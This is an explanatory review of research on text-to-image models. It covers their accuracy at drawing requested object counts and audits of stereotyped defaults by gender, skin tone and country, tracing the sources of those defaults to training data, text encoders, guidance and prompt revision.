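Training changes the model's weights, so the user needs neither boxes nor a counter afterwards. An early paper, *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), compared two versions of Imagen, one trained with an ordinary CLIP text encoder and the other with a CLIP text encoder fine-tuned to count. The version with the fine-tuned encoder was 1.5 to 2 times as likely to draw the requested number. A better encoder can help a model that relies on CLIP, although the tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium suggest that it would not be enough for large crowds.

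Fine-tuning the image network on pictures with exact counts gave disappointing results in experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Yue and Vance. Zhao and colleagues also tried concentrating the training on the noisiest steps, where the layout forms, but this raised exact counts on their synthetic test only from 20% to 25%.

In reward training methods such as Flow-GRPO, the model draws pictures, an automatic scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. Zhao and colleagues used 600 simple prompts from GeckoNum to test a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with Flow-GRPO, and people checked the counts. It drew the right number in at least 95% of pictures for one to four objects, 44% for five, 30% for six and less than 8% for each number from seven to ten. GPT-4o's image generator was right in 71% of pictures for five objects, between 55% and 65% for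 six to nine, and 12.5% for ten.

The sharp drop after four suggests that the model had learned particular small numbers and not a general way of counting. Yue and Vance found the same limit in models trained with Flow-GRPO and a second reward method, DiffusionNFT, both of which had rewarded small counts. For requests of two to eight objects, the two trained models put their pictures in the right order 95% and 92% of the time, compared with 88% for the original model. For 12 to 30 objects, they did so only 38% and 32% of the time, compared with 49% for the original. Reward training could still work for larger numbers, but the scorer would have to count crowds reliably.

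### Computation, appearance and access

CountGen took about 36 seconds per picture on one high-end chip, compared with 8 seconds for SDXL alone and 55 for Bounded Attention. Zafar and colleagues needed about two minutes to optimise a token on a slower chip, and Zeng and colleagues allowed up to 150 rounds. Zhao and colleagues' marked noise requires fine-tuning beforehand but adds almost no time per picture.

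Forcing a layout can make a picture look less natural. When Zafar and colleagues gave SDXL-Turbo a ready-made outline for each object, the counts improved, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. CountGen sometimes produces plainer backgrounds than SDXL, although most raters preferred the SDXL picture in only 23 of 200 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of marking the noise, and the strongest marks gave the most accurate counts but the least natural objects. People judged pictures made with soft bumps, the least accurate of the three methods, about as good as those made with ordinary noise.

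CountGen identifies objects from SDXL's own features, so it avoids the outside detector's errors that affect the count-token methods. But like those methods and the noise method, it needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial image generators usually don't have. They can only reword the prompt or generate several images and count the objects themselves.

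## Whom and what do generators draw when the prompt leaves it open?

A single picture can reveal a wrong count but not a stereotyped default, because a woman and a man are both good answers to the prompt "a nurse". The default shows up only when someone generates many pictures from the same prompt and most of them come out alike. Researchers call this kind of test an audit.

### How an audit works

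An auditor writes neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a surgeon", and generates many pictures from each. A person or program then labels the people shown, for example as women or men. If $F$ pictures show women and $M$ show men, the share of women is $F/(F+M)$. The auditor compares that share with a reference, such as the share of women among real surgeons.

The number of pictures limits how precise the result can be. If the model's true share is $p$, an estimate from $n$ pictures has a 95% margin of error of about

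$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a true share of 50%, that is 10 percentage points with 100 pictures and 22 points with 20.

Two early audits used this approach on jobs. Bianchi and colleagues (2023) gave prompts such as "a photo of the face of a software developer" to an early version of Stable Diffusion. According to the summary in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025), 99% of the software developers looked white and all of the flight attendants looked like women. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) covered about 150 occupations in Stable Diffusion and other models, and found that men and white people dominated the pictures.

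### What a face label can and cannot show

A generated person has no actual gender or ancestry, so a label records how the person looks to the labeller, and its "accuracy" means agreement with human viewers. *Stable Bias* avoided labels by generating pictures of people from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, grouping those pictures by visual similarity, and checking which groups the pictures of workers resembled.

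Most later audits use automatic labels. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used a detector to find each person and cut them out of the picture. A vision-language model then labelled each cutout "female", "male" or "unclear". Cutting people out reduces the risk that a kitchen or workshop in the background will influence the label. The model matched human labels on 228 of 229 test pictures.

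When Girrbach and colleagues added "nonbinary" to the labeller's options, it assigned that label to only 332 of about 5.7 million detected people. Either the generators hardly ever draw people who look nonbinary, or the labeller hardly ever identifies them.

Other traits may not be visible. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that VLM judges could seldom identify nationality, disability, sexual orientation or social class from a picture. For these traits, they answered "neither" for more than 70% of the pictures from neutral prompts. An audit may therefore find few stereotypes about disability only because the labeller couldn't detect them.

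Errors may also be more common for some groups than others, and good overall accuracy can hide this. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 test of commercial face-analysis software, found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women.

### Jobs in four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested whether newer models have weaker defaults. They combined 20 jobs with five neutral wordings and generated 20 pictures for each combination with each of four Stable Diffusion models, 8,000 in total. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, labelled 76.4% of the pictures as showing men.

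The table compares the models in three ways. The third column shows how far each job's pictures are, on average, from an even split, and the fourth compares the share of women with 2023 US labour statistics.

| Model | Share of men | Average distance from 50% | Women, compared with the US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | −27.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | −27.6 points |
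| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | −31.2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | −20.4 points |

SDXL was worse than the oldest model on all three measures, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was only a partial improvement. It drew more women than any other model, but its split between men and women within jobs was as far from even as that of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For example, it drew men in 98% of its pictures of pilots, compared with 80% to 88% for the earlier models.

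The results for male-dominated jobs look reliable. All four models drew men in at least 97% of their pictures of programmers. Sim and colleagues independently tested SDXL in 2024, and 92% of its software developers looked like men, 2% looked like women, and the rest had no clear label.

The results are much less certain for jobs that mostly women do, because studies disagree. Gupta and Brown report that men appeared in 57.6% of pictures of these jobs and made up 40% of SDXL's nurses and 42% of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's. Sim and colleagues found that only 2% of SDXL's nurses looked like men. Girrbach and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and four other models, and women made up 96% of the people in nursing jobs on average. That average could not have exceeded 92% if Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had drawn only 58% women, as Gupta and Brown's figure implies.

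DeepFace may therefore have labelled many generated women as men. Gupta and Brown checked only 50 pictures by hand and agreed with the program on 48, but only about a dozen of those would have been labelled "woman". They also used a setting that makes DeepFace return a label even when it finds no face. SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium normally draw pictures 1,024 pixels wide, but Gupta and Brown generated theirs at 512, which may have distorted some faces. If the error rate varied between models, part of the trend across generations could come from labelling errors.

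Gupta and Brown also conclude that newer models are more sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of the share of men across the five wordings averaged 9.6 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. However, with 20 pictures per wording, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of about 11 points for a job split evenly between men and women.

An exploratory test had OpenAI's GPT-image-1, which is not a plain diffusion model, draw 20 pictures for each of five jobs. On average, 70% showed men, compared with 84% for the four open models on the same jobs. GPT-image-1 drew men in 80% of its pictures of programmers, close to the actual US share of 78%, but in all 20 of its pictures of construction workers. The test used a single prompt wording, and the margin of error for most of the jobs is about 20 percentage points.

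DeepFace also labelled 59% of the people in the 8,000 pictures as white and 0.7% as Indian. The white share rose from 56.7% for the oldest model to 62.0% for the newest. Gupta and Brown did not compare these figures with the workforce.

### Which population should the pictures match?

People use the word "bias" in two ways, as In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?* points out. Some mean any departure from an equal split of men and women, while others mean a departure from the real-world distribution. The choice of definition can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same pictures, as these results from Gupta and Brown illustrate.

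| Job | Women in the US workforce | Women in the four models' pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4% | 0% to 3% |
| Programmer | 22% | 0% to 3% |
| Scientist | 48% | 1% to 18% |
| Nurse | 87% | 58% to 65% |

The pictures of construction workers are extremely skewed compared with an even split between men and women, but they nearly match the workforce. If the labels for nurses are correct, the pictures of nurses are closer to an even split than the profession is, so they weaken the stereotype but underrepresent women.

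The overall figure of 76.4% men also depends on the choice of jobs. Women's share of US workers averages 50% across the 20 jobs in Gupta and Brown's list, so the benchmark happens to be the same whether it is an even split or the workforce average. If the list had more building trades, even a model that matched the workforce exactly would draw a higher share of men.

Choosing the right workforce figure can be difficult too. In the US, women make up about 29% of janitors and building cleaners but 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. Gupta and Brown used 46% for the prompt "cleaner". The models drew women in 8% to 20% of these pictures, which is below all three figures. "Scientist" also covers jobs with very different shares of women, about 20% for physicists and 75% for psychologists. A US figure may also be wrong for a user in another country.

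Girrbach and colleagues made a broader comparison, using 365 occupations with US figures. For each occupation $p$, they subtracted the share of women in the pictures from the share in the workforce:

$$\Delta(p) = R^{\text{workforce}}(p) - R^{\text{pictures}}(p)$$

The five models exaggerated the male majority in 79% to 88% of occupations where most workers are men. Where most workers are women, they exaggerated the female majority in fewer occupations, from 41% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to 63% for FLUX.1-schnell. Overall, the models therefore tend to draw too many men.

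Other studies compare generated pictures with existing ones. *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024) compared the output of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with pictures of more than 150 occupations in its training data. This can show whether the model exaggerated what it learned, but the training pictures may themselves misrepresent the workforce. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) collected 8,000 pictures from Google Image Search for the same prompts it gave the models, which shows what someone would have found without a generator.

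### Beyond jobs

Because most people in pictures are not at work, Girrbach and colleagues wrote 3,217 neutral prompts about activities, places and objects as well as jobs. Typical prompts are "a person is mowing the lawn" and "a person and a cushion". Five open models from the FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 families each drew 200 pictures per prompt. The researchers removed pictures with no person, no clear gender, or both men and women, which left 2.29 million of the 3.2 million.

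The table gives the average share of women for some of the groups of prompts.

| Prompts about | Groups with many women | Groups with few women |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | baby care 88%, crafting 85% | football 2%, lawn mowing 3% |
| Places | schools 68%, childcare 60% | car-related places 7%, industrial workplaces 9% |
| Objects | underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | metal objects 21%, vehicles 26% |
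| Jobs | nursing 96%, veterinary work 90% | installers 0%, construction 1% |

Prompts about jobs produced the most extreme results, so audits limited to jobs can overstate the general skew. Prompts with objects were much more balanced, most of them near 40% women. Prompts with places leaned heavily towards men, and even schools, the places with the most women, reached only 68% women. Men therefore seem to be the usual default, with women appearing mainly where they fit a stereotype.

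Household chores were divided the same way. Women appeared in 68% of the pictures of people doing laundry, 66% of the pictures of people washing dishes, and only 5% of the pictures of outside work on the house. Among activities related to work and money, only teaching, working with animals and writing showed a majority of women.

For most of these activities, there are no statistics on who does them, so Girrbach and colleagues could show only for jobs that the pictures exaggerate real gender differences. They compared the pictures of chores with a study from 1989, and the division of housework may have changed since. For computer games, where women appeared in 9% of the pictures, they cite research suggesting that the male gamer is more a stereotype than a reality.

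The five models ranked jobs and activities very similarly by the share of women they drew. The rank correlation between any two models was between 0.87 and 0.95 for jobs and between 0.71 and 0.87 for activities. Larger models were not noticeably less skewed than smaller ones.

Gender often comes together with other traits. Porikli and Porikli generated more than 16,000 pictures on 160 topics with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1, and people labelled them. For "a person making pizza", FLUX.1 mostly drew white men, typically with beards and hats, while for "a person making sushi" it mainly drew Asian women. For prompts about terrorists, more than 90% of the people both models drew looked Middle Eastern.

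### Stereotypes in newer models

Dai and colleagues took stereotypes that people had written to test language models and turned 4,705 of them into scenes, each with a neutral prompt, a stereotyped one and one for the opposite. One neutral prompt is "A person sprinting on a track field", and the other two prompts for that scene specify a Black person or a white person. Qwen-Image drew three pictures from each prompt, and Dai and colleagues kept the 1,831 scenes in which at least one of two VLM judges rated the neutral pictures as leaning towards the stereotype.

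In these scenes, 52% of the neutral pictures showed the stereotype and 5% showed the opposite. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the figures were 37% and 3.5%. These are not general rates, because Dai and colleagues chose scenes that had a default and calculated the rates from the same pictures they had used to select the scenes.

A later test gives a better estimate of the general rate. Qwen-Image generated new pictures for 300 of the selected scenes and 300 of the rejected ones, and the pictures leaned towards the stereotype for 61.2% of the selected scenes and 8.7% of the rejected ones. If these rates hold across all 4,705 scenes, about 29% have a stereotyped default in Qwen-Image.

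Some commercial products had similar defaults in the selected scenes. On a scale from 0 to 5 (most stereotyped), the neutral pictures averaged 3.49 for GPT Image 2, 3.39 for Qwen-Image and 3.16 for Nano Banana 2. GPT Image 2 matched the prompt in 99.6% of its pictures, the most of the four models, so following prompts well did not prevent stereotypes. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21% of requests, mostly those involving race, religion or profession, which makes its score harder to compare.

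The default can override an explicit request. In scenes where all three of Qwen-Image's pictures from neutral prompts showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. Of the pictures meant to show the opposite, 31% showed the stereotype. When Dai and colleagues asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", every picture they sampled showed a man.

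### Income and skin tone

Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, tested prompts that mention income but not skin tone. They asked for an ID photo of a person in one of 210 occupations "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". A second version of each prompt added details such as a neutral expression and a plain background. They gave all 840 prompts to each of three commercial systems and got 2,515 usable portraits.

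The vision-language model GPT-5 mini then rated each face on the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

| System | High income, average tone | Low income, average tone | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 1.82 |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.70 |

All three systems drew people from low-income families with darker skin, and in two of them the difference was very large. Across the systems, 96% of people from high-income families had a tone in the lighter half of the scale, compared with 69% of those from low-income families. Both groups had the same occupations, so occupation can't explain the difference. Fixing the expression and background reduced the difference slightly, but the reduction could be due to chance.

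On photographs with known skin tones, GPT-5 mini's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 steps. The model still agreed with the reference labels better than any of the 60 people who took the same test. Errors of that size matter for a single portrait but largely cancel out in an average over hundreds, unless the model systematically rates one group as darker than it is. Maurya and colleagues did not check its ratings of generated faces.

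Skin tone and income are also linked in real societies, but Maurya and colleagues did not compare the pictures with any population, so their results show that the systems make the connection but not whether they exaggerate it. Every prompt also included an income, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two groups the default resembles. *Exposing Blindspots*, a study mainly about cultural scenes, used neutral prompts for 12 jobs, with ten pictures per job from each model. Light skin dominated in most of the jobs.

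### Cars, laptops and teddy bears

A stereotype can affect a picture with no people in it. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) had five models draw eight everyday objects, first without naming a user and then for each of nine groups defined by age, gender or ethnicity. A typical prompt was "car for women, one product only, no people". They collected 20 pictures per prompt, 8,000 in all. GPT-4o labelled eight attributes in each picture, including colour and, for cars, body type. People checked 1,040 of the labels and agreed with 92.3%.

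Prompts for a car for men mostly produced sedans, while those for women produced compact cars or hatchbacks. FLUX.2 Pro made laptops for women rose gold and sofas for men charcoal grey. GPT Image-1 made teddy bears for Black people chocolate brown and sometimes printed the group's name on the object, such as "Latinx Time" on a clock. Qwen-Image printed faces of people from the named group on cups and toasters. Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro drew a menstrual cup for "cup for women", which could be a reasonable reading of an ambiguous phrase.

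Choi and colleagues report that all 20 pictures in a set shared the same value of an attribute in 26.6% of cases. That is 852 cases out of 3,200, the total that 400 sets with eight attributes each would give. The attributes include whether there is text on the object or in the background. Twenty laptops with no text in the background are not a stereotype, so the figure overstates how often the group determined the design.

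To find out whom the default object resembles, Choi and colleagues compared the pictures for each group $g$ with the pictures from the prompt that named no user. For each attribute $a$ in the set $A$, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which is 0 when two distributions are the same and 1 when they have nothing in common, and averaged the results:

$$\text{BDS}(g) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \text{JS}\left(P^{(a)}_{\text{base}},\, P^{(a)}_{g}\right)$$

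The average was lowest for middle-aged people (0.222) and white people (0.234), and highest for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295). Choi and colleagues conclude that a supposedly neutral object looks most like one made for middle-aged or white people. The gaps are fairly small, though, and the order varied between models and objects. The phrase "for middle-aged people" may also simply suggest fewer changes to a car than "for elderly people" does.

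### Places without a country

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) used the same kind of comparison for countries. It had five open models draw subjects such as a house, a dessert or a wedding couple, first with China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria or the United States named in the prompt and then with no country named. The researchers grouped the pictures by visual similarity and compared how each country's pictures spread over the groups.

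When the prompt named no country, the pictures were most similar to those for the United States, with a similarity score of 0.892. That is about as similar as the pictures for China and Korea were to each other (0.888), or those for Kenya and Nigeria (0.864). All five models gave nearly the same result, including Qwen-Image, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In all five, the pictures with no country named also looked modern rather than traditional, as did those for the United States.

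None of the six countries is in Europe or Latin America, so "like the United States" may mean "like a rich Western country". Porikli and Porikli cite an earlier study by Naik and Nushi, in which pictures from prompts without a location often resembled the United States or Germany. The scores also rely on CLIP's representation of pictures, which may distinguish some cultures better than others.

Naming a country in the prompt replaces the default but can introduce another stereotype. *Exposing Blindspots* includes examples of Kenya full of wildlife, safari scenes set in Nigeria, and Chinese subjects drawn in a Japanese style. Products that rewrite the prompt before drawing can also add cultural stereotypes in the rewrite.

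### What the pictures do to viewers

Sim and colleagues tested whether stereotyped pictures strengthen people's stereotypes, in three experiments with 1,881 people in the United States. The participants believed they were evaluating a new image generator, so they chose prompts from a list and rated how realistic the pictures looked. SDXL generated the pictures, but the researchers controlled how many women and men appeared in each of 12 jobs.

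Afterwards, the participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. Someone who associates brilliance with men will sort faster when words for men and words for brilliance share a key. A score of 0 means no difference, and a positive score means a stronger link between men and brilliance.

In the first experiment, people who had seen only objects scored 0.20. Those who had seen only stereotyped pictures of workers scored 0.18, so the pictures did not increase the bias. The 95% interval rules out an increase of more than about 0.16 standard deviations. Seeing an equal mix of women and men made no clear difference either (0.22).

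Pictures that reversed the stereotype, such as four female physicists, lowered the score to 0.10, a drop of 0.29 standard deviations. In the second experiment, the drop was 0.21 compared with people who had seen no pictures, but only 0.13, which could be due to chance, compared with people who had seen pictures of objects. In the third there was no drop. The simple average of the three comparisons with the objects group is 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.24, so any effect is small.

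In the third experiment, participants also said how they would like generators to show women and men at work. Of these participants, 44% wanted pictures to match the real shares of women and men, 32% wanted equal numbers, and only 4% wanted pictures that go against the stereotype to reduce inequality.

These experiments used a single session with about 50 pictures of workers, and repeated exposure may have a greater effect. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had 100 people judge who looked like a financial manager, both before and after seeing Stable Diffusion's pictures, with a control group. They report that people became more biased after interacting with biased systems, including this image generator.

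Another of their experiments shows how such an effect can build up. People judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that leaned towards "sad". Over 300 rounds, the share of "sad" answers that people gave before seeing the AI's answer rose from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last. But the AI gave an explicit answer every time, so pictures that people merely scroll past could have a much weaker effect.

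Photographs from search engines may have a similar influence. Scimex's *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias* describes an experiment in which 450 people looked up occupations on either Google News or Google Images. Those who searched for images were more likely to report gender biases.

Sim and colleagues also found that more frequent users of image generators agreed more strongly with sexist statements and with the idea that men are more brilliant than women. The correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.21 in the second experiment. Generators may encourage these attitudes, or people who already hold them may use generators more.

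## Where do the stereotyped defaults come from?

A written description can leave out most of a scene, but a picture has to show it. Someone who writes "a monkey cutting a cake" need not mention a knife, but the picture needs some cutting tool. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) describes several such gaps. Writers omit what everyone expects, such as clothes on people or a source of light. They use general words like "toy" where a picture must show one particular toy. They also seldom name the country, which determines what breakfast and banknotes look like and which side a car's steering wheel is on.

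English also lets a writer mention a boss without revealing the person's sex. Hutchinson and colleagues predicted that "a boss addressing workers" might produce a man, because a model is likely to fill gaps from correlations in its training data, but they did not test this. Later researchers have looked for the source of stereotyped defaults at every stage between the training pictures and the finished image. Showing that one stage is a cause requires changing it while keeping the rest fixed, which only some of these researchers did.

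### Who appears in the training pictures

Diffusion models learn the regularities in their training pictures, including arbitrary ones. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) gave each handwritten digit its own background colour, such as red for 0, and trained small models on the pictures. In one version, 90% of each digit's pictures had its assigned colour. The trained models drew most digits on the assigned colour, at rates somewhat below or above 90% depending on the settings. Nothing else links 0 with red, so the training pictures must have caused the association.

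Retraining Stable Diffusion on a different mix of people would be very expensive, so researchers usually compare its pictures with the ones it learned from. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) makes this comparison for 62 occupations. For each one, the researchers sampled 500 pictures whose captions named that occupation from LAION, the public training set. They then had Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 generate 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They used CLIP to label the people as women or men, and kept only pictures with a single face and a confident label.

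Their measure of bias amplification compares two distances from an even split. If $T$ is the percentage of women in the training pictures and $G$ the percentage in the generated ones, then

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Suppose 70% of the training pictures for an occupation show men, and 90% of the generated pictures do. Then $T = 30$, $G = 10$, and $A = 40 - 20 = 20$ percentage points. A value of 0 means the model reproduces the skew in the training pictures, and a negative value means the model weakens it. The formula does not account for the direction of the skew, so a change from 70% men to 70% women would also give 0. Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations where the majority switched.

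Women made up 10% of the engineers that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated, the same share as in training pictures whose captions, like the prompts, did not mention the person's sex. They made up 40% of the engineers whose captions did mention it, and 25% of all engineers in the training pictures. Comparing the generated pictures with all the training pictures had made the model seem to amplify the skew by an average of 12.57 points.

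The gap arises because people tend to mention what they find unusual. The captions stated the sex of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. If 20 of 100 mechanics are women, removing every caption that mentions sex leaves about 6 women and 56 men, so the share of women drops from 20% to about 10%. A neutral prompt such as "a mechanic" therefore resembles the captions people write for male mechanics.

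The table shows how the average amplification shrank as Seshadri and colleagues made the captions and prompts more alike.

| Training pictures used for comparison | Amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not mention sex | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
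| Any caption, with the captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because many captions state the person's sex, and the model followed them 98% of the time. For captions that did not state it, amplification was 2.05 points. To detect hints in names such as "Leana Wen", the researchers used a program that guesses sex from first names. It probably works less well for non-Western names, so some captions they counted as neutral may still have contained a hint.

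This comparison is correlational, but it suggests that large amplification by the model is unlikely to explain most of the skew in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The skew also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

### How the text encoder ties words to groups

The text encoder that processes the captions has usually learned its own associations from other data. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the contribution of the encoder, CLIP, because its training images and captions are not public.

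CLIP links occupations with gender. *FAIRT2V* (2026), a paper on text-to-video models, found that CLIP's vectors for neutral descriptions of 16 common occupations formed clusters that matched gender stereotypes. The more strongly CLIP linked an occupation with a gender, the more skewed the generated videos tended to be. This correlation alone doesn't show that CLIP causes the skew, since CLIP and the video model could have learned the same stereotype separately.

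Experiments that change the text encoder come closer to showing where the defaults come from. *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (2024) changes only the vector that represents a single word as it enters the encoder, which is just 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. This was enough to change what the model draws by default, including the sex of people in a given profession. *LightFair* (2025) adjusted Stable Diffusion's text encoder to weaken its gender associations, and the pictures became less skewed.

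These results show that the text vectors affect the default, but not that the default began there. Changing the vectors could also compensate for a bias in the image network, just as steering slightly left corrects a car that pulls right. *LightFair* measured a larger skew after the image network had processed the vectors than in the vectors themselves, which suggests that both parts contribute.

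*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that newer models that use language models as encoders followed prompts more closely than older designs but drew more skewed groups of people. Qwen-Image had the highest bias score. The two kinds of model differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show whether the encoder caused the difference. The newer models also place a fixed instruction, called a system prompt, before the user's text to tell the language model how to interpret it. In a second experiment, removing this instruction weakened the gender associations in the text vectors.

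### Grammar and the language of the prompt

Translating a prompt can change the apparent sex of the person in the picture. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, gave the MultiFusion model the English word "doctor" and the German "Doktor", with the same seed and sentence structure. The two pictures were almost identical except for the person's apparent sex.

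In German, "Doktor" is a masculine noun that people also use for doctors in general. To test whether such nouns skew pictures further towards one gender, Friedrich and colleagues translated prompts for 150 occupations and 20 adjectives from English into eight languages. Five open models generated more than 1.8 million pictures, and a face classifier labelled them. For each language, the researchers measured how far the share of men or women was from 50%, averaged over the prompts. This skew varied between languages but had no clear connection with grammatical gender. MultiFusion's pictures, for example, were much more skewed in Spanish than in French, although both languages have masculine and feminine nouns.

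Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, found a strong effect with a different design. They collected 200 nouns from French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian whose grammatical gender conflicts with the gender stereotype, such as the French *sentinelle* (guard), which is feminine, and *commérage* (gossip), which is masculine. In April 2025 they had DALL·E 3, Ideogram v3 and FLUX 1.1 Pro draw a person for each noun, and compared the images with those generated from English and Chinese translations of the prompts.

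With the masculine nouns, 73% of the people looked male, compared with 22% for the English translations. The increase was significant in all 15 combinations of language and model. Feminine nouns had a much weaker effect. The paper's abstract reports that the share of women rose from 28% in English to 38%, but the English prompts average 35% across the 15 separate results, so the rise is only about 3 points. In German and Russian, DALL·E 3 drew far fewer women with the feminine noun than with the English word.

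Part of the masculine effect may come from the translations. One of the German nouns is *Wildfang*, which the researchers translated as "tomboy". The English word means a girl, so the low share of men in its images is weak evidence about the effect of grammar. The prompts also had masculine or feminine articles and adjectives, so the experiment tested the grammar of the whole prompt and not just the noun.

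The two studies may still be compatible, because the average distance from 50% can stay the same even when a model draws more men. Suppose a model draws men in 20% of images for "nurse" and 80% for "engineer" in English, so each share is 30 points from an even split. If masculine nouns raise both shares by 20 points, to 40% and 100%, the distances become 10 and 50 points, and the average is still 30. Saeed and colleagues looked at the direction of the change, and they chose words whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype.

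Friedrich and colleagues also tried the German gender star, which combines the masculine and feminine forms of a word, as in *Jurist\*in* for a lawyer. It often changed the person in the image from a man to a woman, but not the reverse. They point to how the encoder splits the word into a masculine stem, a star and a feminine ending. The feminine word *Juristin* has the same stem and ending, so the image model receives nearly the same input for both forms.

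The language of a prompt can affect the apparent race of the people in a picture as well as their sex. In *BAFIS* (2026), the share of white-looking faces in pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium rose by about 30% when the prompts changed from English to German. This may be because a German prompt implies a scene in Germany.

### How guidance narrows the choice

Guidance exaggerates whatever sets a caption apart, which can include a person's sex. Suppose again that men appear in 70% of the training pictures for an occupation, and that women and men are equally common in the training set as a whole. In the ideal case, a guidance weight $w$ changes the odds of drawing a man to

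$$\text{odds} = \left(\frac{70}{30}\right)^{1+w}$$

Without guidance ($w = 0$), 70% of the people are men. The share is 84% at $w = 1$ and 90% at $w = 1.6$, so guidance alone could in principle raise the share of men from 70% in the data to 90% in the output. The calculation assumes that only sex distinguishes the pictures, so it poorly predicts the size of the effect in a real model.

Roos and colleagues tested the effect by changing the guidance weight in trained models. Besides the digits, they used a model trained on faces, in which most young people were women and most old people were men. As the weight rose, more pictures followed the pattern in the training data. The pattern was weaker than in the data at low weights with few steps, and stronger at high weights. The trained network stayed the same, so the sampling settings must have caused the difference. These were small models that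 take a category instead of a sentence. The paper gives the skew in the face data as 95% in one place and 99.5% in another, so the exact amount of amplification for faces is uncertain.

The number of denoising steps also matters. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3% as the number of steps increased. They suspect that a sampler with few steps makes numerical errors early on, which occasionally push a picture away from the most common type. Pictures made with very few steps are also rougher, so the vision model that labelled them may have made more mistakes. However, the share of women kept falling after an automatic quality score had levelled off, which suggests that labelling mistakes don't explain the whole trend.

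### Details that prompt revision adds

In many products, before the image model starts, a language model adds some of the details the prompt leaves out. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) reports that Imagen 4's revision of "a couple" described a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset, and that DALL·E 3's revision of "an opposition politician in Australia" added the Sydney Opera House and a koala.

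Their audit, WORLDVIEW, appeared in September 2026. It starts from 280 short English prompts about everyday subjects, 20 in each of 14 areas such as housing, politics, work and holidays. The researchers used each prompt without a country and then in 31 versions that each add a country or region and are written in a language people use there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. These versions cover 15 languages and bring the total to 8,960 prompts.

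Urman and colleagues collected revised prompts and pictures from DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. They chose these systems because their programming interfaces return the revised prompt. For GPT-Image-1.5, they selected the language model gpt-5.4-nano to revise the prompts. Imagen 4 answered every request, but DALL·E 3 refused many political requests, including 72% of those about China and 50% of those about Russia, compared with less than 17% of those about English-speaking countries.

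To measure how much a country changes the revision, they turned each revised prompt into a vector $e$ with a language model that gives similar texts similar vectors. The contextual markedness score is

$$\text{CMS} = 1 - \cos(e_{\text{no country}},\, e_{\text{country}})$$

A score of 0 means the two revisions have the same vector. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest average, up to 0.47 in DALL·E 3. Scores were also high for the Middle East and North Africa. The default in these systems is therefore closest to an American scene, as it was in the earlier comparison of open models. Language may account for some of the gap, because the prompts without a country were in English, like those for the United States and the United Kingdom.

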